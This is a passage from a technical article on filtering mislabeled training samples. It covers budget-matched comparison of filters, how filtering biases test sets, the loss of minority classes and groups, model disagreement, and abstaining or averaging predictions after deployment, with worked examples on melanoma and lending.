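| Number of groups | Images removed | Intact images removed | Share of removed images that were corrupted | Share of corrupted images found |
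|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,350 | 4,890 | 33.5% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 16,610 | 14,110 | 15.0% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 18,070 | 15,570 | 13.8% | 99.8% |

Even with two groups, only a third of the removed images were corrupted. This is still far better than the 5% expected from random removal, and only about 40 corrupted images remained in the data. The filter appears much less precise with three or four groups, entirely because those versions removed more images. When Chen and colleagues ranked the images by each version's risk score and removed only the 7,350 with the highest risk, the corrupted share was 33.5% to 33.6% for all three versions.

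The same problem can make a useless change look like an improvement. Chen and colleagues added a new distance measure to the filter, sorted the images into four groups instead of three, and kept the two cleanest. The number of intact images removed, averaged over four corruption rates, fell from 7,389 to 2,289. The old filter removed even fewer, 2,054, when it also used four groups and kept two. When these four-group versions were set to remove as many images in total as the original three-group filter, each removed about 7,560 intact ones.

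Another way to compare filters is to match recall, the share of corrupted samples they find. A version that ignored how hard images were to learn seemed best at 5% corruption, but when it had to find as many corrupted images as the others, it removed over three times as many intact ones. Matching recall requires knowing which samples are corrupted, so it works only in artificial tests, while a developer can match budgets on any dataset.

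Some differences remain after matching. At 40% corruption with two groups, finding 98% of the corrupted images meant removing 80% of the intact ones, but with four groups it meant removing only 14%.

The experiment also gives some idea of which intact images a filter removes. Chen and colleagues called an intact image difficult if it was among the hardest fifth of its class to learn. Difficult images made up 53% of the intact images removed at 5% corruption, and almost none at 40%. The 53% figure depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 18% when only the hardest tenth counted as difficult and rising to 81% when the hardest 30% did. The filter used difficulty as one of its criteria, so some excess of difficult images is unsurprising.

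Chen and colleagues measured how well filters find corrupted images, but not how well a model performs after training on the remaining images. To measure that, a developer can remove 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the samples with each filter, remove the same numbers at random, and compare the trained models at each percentage.

### Test sets that give the wrong answer

A developer who filters the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets also removes hard samples from the test set. In the earlier example, two models were each 90% accurate on 1,000 samples and disagreed on 80, and each got 40 of those right. Without those 80, each model is right on 860 of 920 samples, so its accuracy rises to 93.5% although the model hasn't changed. If the developer also removed the 60 samples that both models got wrong, accuracy would be 100%.

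It is better to keep the disputed samples in the test set and report accuracy on them separately. These samples should be identified using models other than those being tested, because two equally accurate two-class models always score exactly 50% on the samples where they disagree.

Random errors in the test labels make a real gain look smaller. As shown earlier, 10% random errors in two-class labels shrink the gap between two models' error rates to 80% of its true size. If filtering lowers the true error from 5% to 4%, a drop of a fifth, the measured error falls only from 14% to 13.2%, a drop of about a seventeenth. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many test samples. A developer who knows that the noise rate is 10% can recover the true error by subtracting 0.10 from the measured error and dividing by 0.80.

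Label errors that depend on the input can hide a gain or even lead a developer to choose the worse model. Suppose 10% of lesions are early melanomas that doctors record as harmless 60% of the time, in both the training and test data, and all other labels are right. A model trained on all the labels learns to call these lesions harmless. If it makes no other mistakes, its true error is 10%, but its measured error is only 4%, because only 40% of the melanomas are labeled "melanoma" in the test data. A model trained on corrected labels recognizes all the melanomas and has no true error, but its measured error is 6%, because the other 60% of the melanomas are labeled harmless.

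Dobles Montalvan and colleagues cannot rule out that cleaning helped, because their training and test labels came from the same source. They did not clean the test labels, since using the same methods would have been circular. They suggest reviewing flagged apps by hand to build a better test set.

To measure the difference between two models' accuracies, a developer only needs to relabel the test samples on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 800 of 10,000 samples, the other 9,200 contribute equally to both accuracies. In the melanoma example, the samples to relabel would be the ones with unreliable labels. The people relabeling them shouldn't see the recorded labels or the models' predictions, and should be able to answer that the input does not determine the class. To estimate each model's accuracy, the developer also needs to relabel a random selection of the remaining samples.

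### Classes and groups that lose samples

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets much worse at recognizing a small class. Suppose 300 of 10,000 training samples are melanomas, and a filter removes 500 samples, including 180 melanomas. That is 5% of the data but 60% of the melanomas. If the share of melanomas that the model recognizes then falls from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.9 points, because melanomas make up 3% of cases. A one-point gain in accuracy on harmless moles would more than offset that drop.

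*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* warns that a minority class or group might disappear from the filtered data. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, observed this with data pruning, which does not specifically target wrong labels. One of the methods they tested keeps the samples for which the probability of the recorded label varies most during training. For one network on CIFAR-100, this method gave arguably the best average accuracy of all the methods, but very low accuracy on the worst class. When it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes completely, although all classes started with the same number of images. It also tended to remove more images from classes that were already difficult for the network.

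Vysogorets and colleagues use a small example to show how the balance between classes affects errors. Each input is a single number, and the numbers cluster around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one class and around 1 with a standard deviation of 1 in the other. With equally many samples from each class, the threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Keeping half as many samples from the narrow class moves the best threshold toward it, and both classes then have an error of 9.1%. This helps the wide class but raises the average error across the two classes from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

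Their own method follows this idea by measuring each class's error on validation data, keeping more samples from classes with higher error, and removing samples at random within each class. In their tests, this greatly reduced the differences between classes, with a tolerable drop in average accuracy. Removing samples at random also avoids discarding a class's rare members first, which a filter based on model votes may do.

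For groups of people, the evidence is less clear. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, evaluated more than 26,000 models on five census, credit and health datasets. Across all kinds of cleaning, including filling in missing values and replacing outliers, fairness was more likely to get worse than to improve. For suspected label errors, they used Cleanlab and changed the flagged labels instead of discarding the samples. Accuracy improved in most cases, but the effect on fairness depended on the measure:

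- The gap in recall between groups usually shrank. In lending, recall is the share of people who would repay a loan that the model approves.
- The gap in precision usually grew. Precision is the share of approved people who do repay.

Guha and colleagues did not find that Cleanlab generally flagged more labels in disadvantaged groups. However, their datasets have no verified labels, so nobody knows whether the flags were equally reliable for every group. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) reports that errors in the training or test labels can make comparisons between groups unreliable, especially for smaller groups.

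Discarding samples from a group also makes predictions for that group depend more on chance. *Observational Multiplicity*, by George and colleagues, studies how much a predicted probability would vary if chance had produced different training labels. In its simplest case, a logistic regression model learns about two groups from separate features. The variance of the prediction for a group of n people is then about p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability of the outcome. If p is 0.5, predictions typically vary by 0.5 percentage points for a group of 10,000 and by 5 points for a group of 100. If a filter removes half of the smaller group, its predictions typically vary by 7 points.

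Before discarding anything, and again afterward, a developer should therefore count the following for every class and every known group:

- samples in the training set, and how many the filter would remove
- samples left, including how many from each class within the group
- removed samples whose labels turned out to be right in a hand check
- test samples, since a result based on 20 people means little
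- errors of each kind on the test set, and the number of test inputs on which models trained with different seeds disagree

These counts can't reveal harm to groups that nobody has recorded. The pink melanomas in the earlier examples have no group label, so a developer would notice their loss only by looking at the removed samples.

### Whether later models agree more

If wrong labels cause some of the disagreement between models, removing them should make the next models agree more. Semenova and colleagues, who found that disagreement among good decision trees tended to rise with label noise, also derived an upper limit on it. If the best model's training error is L and the tolerance is θ, two distinct sets of predictions from the Rashomon set differ on average on at most a share

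2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ

of the training samples. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is 29% when L is 15% and 13% when L is 5%.

Filtering lowers L, but this is partly trivial, because removing the samples that models get wrong leaves samples on which they make fewer errors and disagree less. To find out whether the new models really agree more, a developer has to compare their predictions on unfiltered test inputs.

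In *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, Cavus and Biecek (2024) filter out features rather than samples, so their results don't directly show whether discarding samples helps. They drop the columns of a table that show no statistical link to the class. Their plots suggest that this reduced conflicts between models on 21 datasets, but a direct test found no significant effect on either of their measures (p = 0.78 and p = 0.88). A second test, which accounted for how they had balanced the classes, found a significant difference in one measure, which they interpret as an increase in conflicts.

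Two of their balancing methods do remove samples. Undersampling drops random samples from the larger class until both classes are equally common, while Near Miss keeps the larger-class samples closest to the smaller class. Both significantly increased conflicts between models compared with the original data. Methods that balance the classes by adding samples did too, so the loss of data cannot be the only reason. Undersampling can also remove nearly all the data. In one dataset, the larger class is about 130 times as common as the smaller one, so balancing all 4,177 samples this way would leave only 64. The results are a reason for caution about removing large amounts of data, but neither undersampling nor Near Miss targets wrong labels or disputed samples.

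In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) compare same-sized versions of a dataset that differ in a few samples. They find fewer conflicts between models when the classes overlap more, which appears to contradict Semenova and colleagues' result. The results differ because Ganesh and colleagues define a good model by a fixed error threshold, while Semenova and colleagues measure error relative to the best model.

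Suppose four models make 8, 9, 10 and 10 errors on 100 training samples, and a fifth makes 11. The first four count as good under either a fixed limit of ten errors or a relative limit of two more errors than the best model. If a hard sample that only the fifth model gets right replaces one that all five classify correctly, the first four make 9, 10, 11 and 11 errors, and the fifth still makes 11. The set of good models then shrinks from four to two under the fixed limit but grows from four to five under the relative limit.

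Ganesh and colleagues prove that, under a fixed error limit, the set of good models cannot grow when one sample is replaced by another that is at least as hard for every good model. Disputed samples often don't meet this condition, because a sample that is hard for one good model may be easy for another. The proof also covers only replacing samples. Deleting them under a fixed limit could increase the number of good models. For example, if a developer deletes five samples that every model gets wrong, a model with 14 errors in 100 samples now has 9 errors in 95 (9.5%) and meets a 10% limit.

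Ganesh and colleagues experimented with choosing which new samples to label and with filling in missing values. For samples to label, more overlap between the classes was associated with fewer conflicting predictions, strongly for logistic regression and weakly for random forests. Depending on how missing values were filled in, 14% to 24% of people had conflicting income predictions. Ganesh and colleagues do not treat fewer conflicts as always better, because if every bank used models that agreed, the same people would be turned down everywhere.

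None of these studies tested how discarding disputed samples affects agreement between models. A developer can test this by training ten models on all the data and ten on the filtered data, then counting the inputs on which each group disagrees in the same untouched test set. The comparison should be made both for models within a point of the best accuracy in their group and for all models that meet one fixed accuracy standard. Greater agreement is an improvement only if accuracy on checked labels does not fall, because filtering can also lead every model to make the same mistake.

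### Ambiguous inputs after deployment

Discarding ambiguous samples doesn't prevent similar inputs from arriving once the model is in use. If a tenth of new photographs are too blurred to show whether a lesion is a melanoma, cleaning the training set won't change that. A model that never trained on blurred photographs may even be overconfident about them.

When the models disagree, the system can abstain and pass the case to a person. In the example with two models and 1,000 inputs, abstaining on the 80 disputed inputs gives 93.5% accuracy on the other 920. The misleading test gave the same figure, but here it is legitimate because the system actually withholds those 80 answers. The developer must report that the system answers only 92% of cases. If a doctor gets 90% of the remaining 80 right, overall accuracy is (860 + 72)/1,000 = 93.2%. The 60 errors that both models share still go unnoticed.

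George and colleagues use only one kind of model to decide when to abstain. Like Nagaraj and colleagues, they retrain it many times on redrawn labels, but they draw the labels from the model's own predicted probabilities instead of assumed error rates. The variance of a sample's predictions, which they call regret, measures how much its prediction depends on chance in the labels. On three datasets with simulated labels, predicted probabilities were usually more accurate for low-regret samples than for all samples. Choosing samples by regret came close to the best possible choice on bank marketing data, but worked less well on breast cancer and sleep apnea data.

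They also applied the method to about 13 million US home loans. With different labels, the predicted probability of a late payment would typically change by less than one percentage point for 98% of the loans, and by about 15 points in the most extreme case. Borrowers with a recorded late payment were more likely to have high regret, so a system that abstains on high-regret cases would withhold predictions for them more often. Developers should therefore count abstentions by group too.

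An input can have low regret even when its outcome is uncertain. If 10,000 nearly identical cases are split evenly between two outcomes, every retrained model will predict a probability close to 50%. The variance is tiny, but either answer would be wrong about half the time. An abstention rule should therefore depend on both how much the predictions vary and how close they are to 50%.

A developer can also average the models' probabilities. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use a known formula that links the benefit of averaging to disagreement. For two models,

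error of the average = average of the two errors − D/4,

where error is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, and D is the mean squared difference between the models' predictions. Suppose two models give a melanoma probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36, or 0.185 on average. D is 0.25, so the error of the averaged prediction, 0.65, is 0.185 − 0.0625 = 0.1225. Averaging helps most where models disagree, provided their individual errors are about the same.

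Averaging more models also makes the result depend less on which ones a developer trained. Eaton and colleagues study stacking, in which a linear regression learns how to weight the predictions of k independently trained models. If two teams each stack their own k models, the expected value of D between the teams' predictions is at most 4(Rₖ − R₂ₖ), where Rₖ is the expected squared error with k models. If going from 10 to 20 models lowers this error from 0.110 to 0.108, the expected value of D with 10 models is at most 0.008, so the teams' predictions typically differ by no more than 9 percentage points. A developer can keep doubling the number of models until the error on held-out data barely falls.

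The guarantee applies to predicted probabilities, so the predicted classes can still conflict. One team's ensemble might give a blurred photograph a 51% probability of melanoma and the other's 49%. Averaging more models would leave the prediction near 50%, because they can't add information that the photograph lacks. The system should then abstain or report the probability instead of a class.
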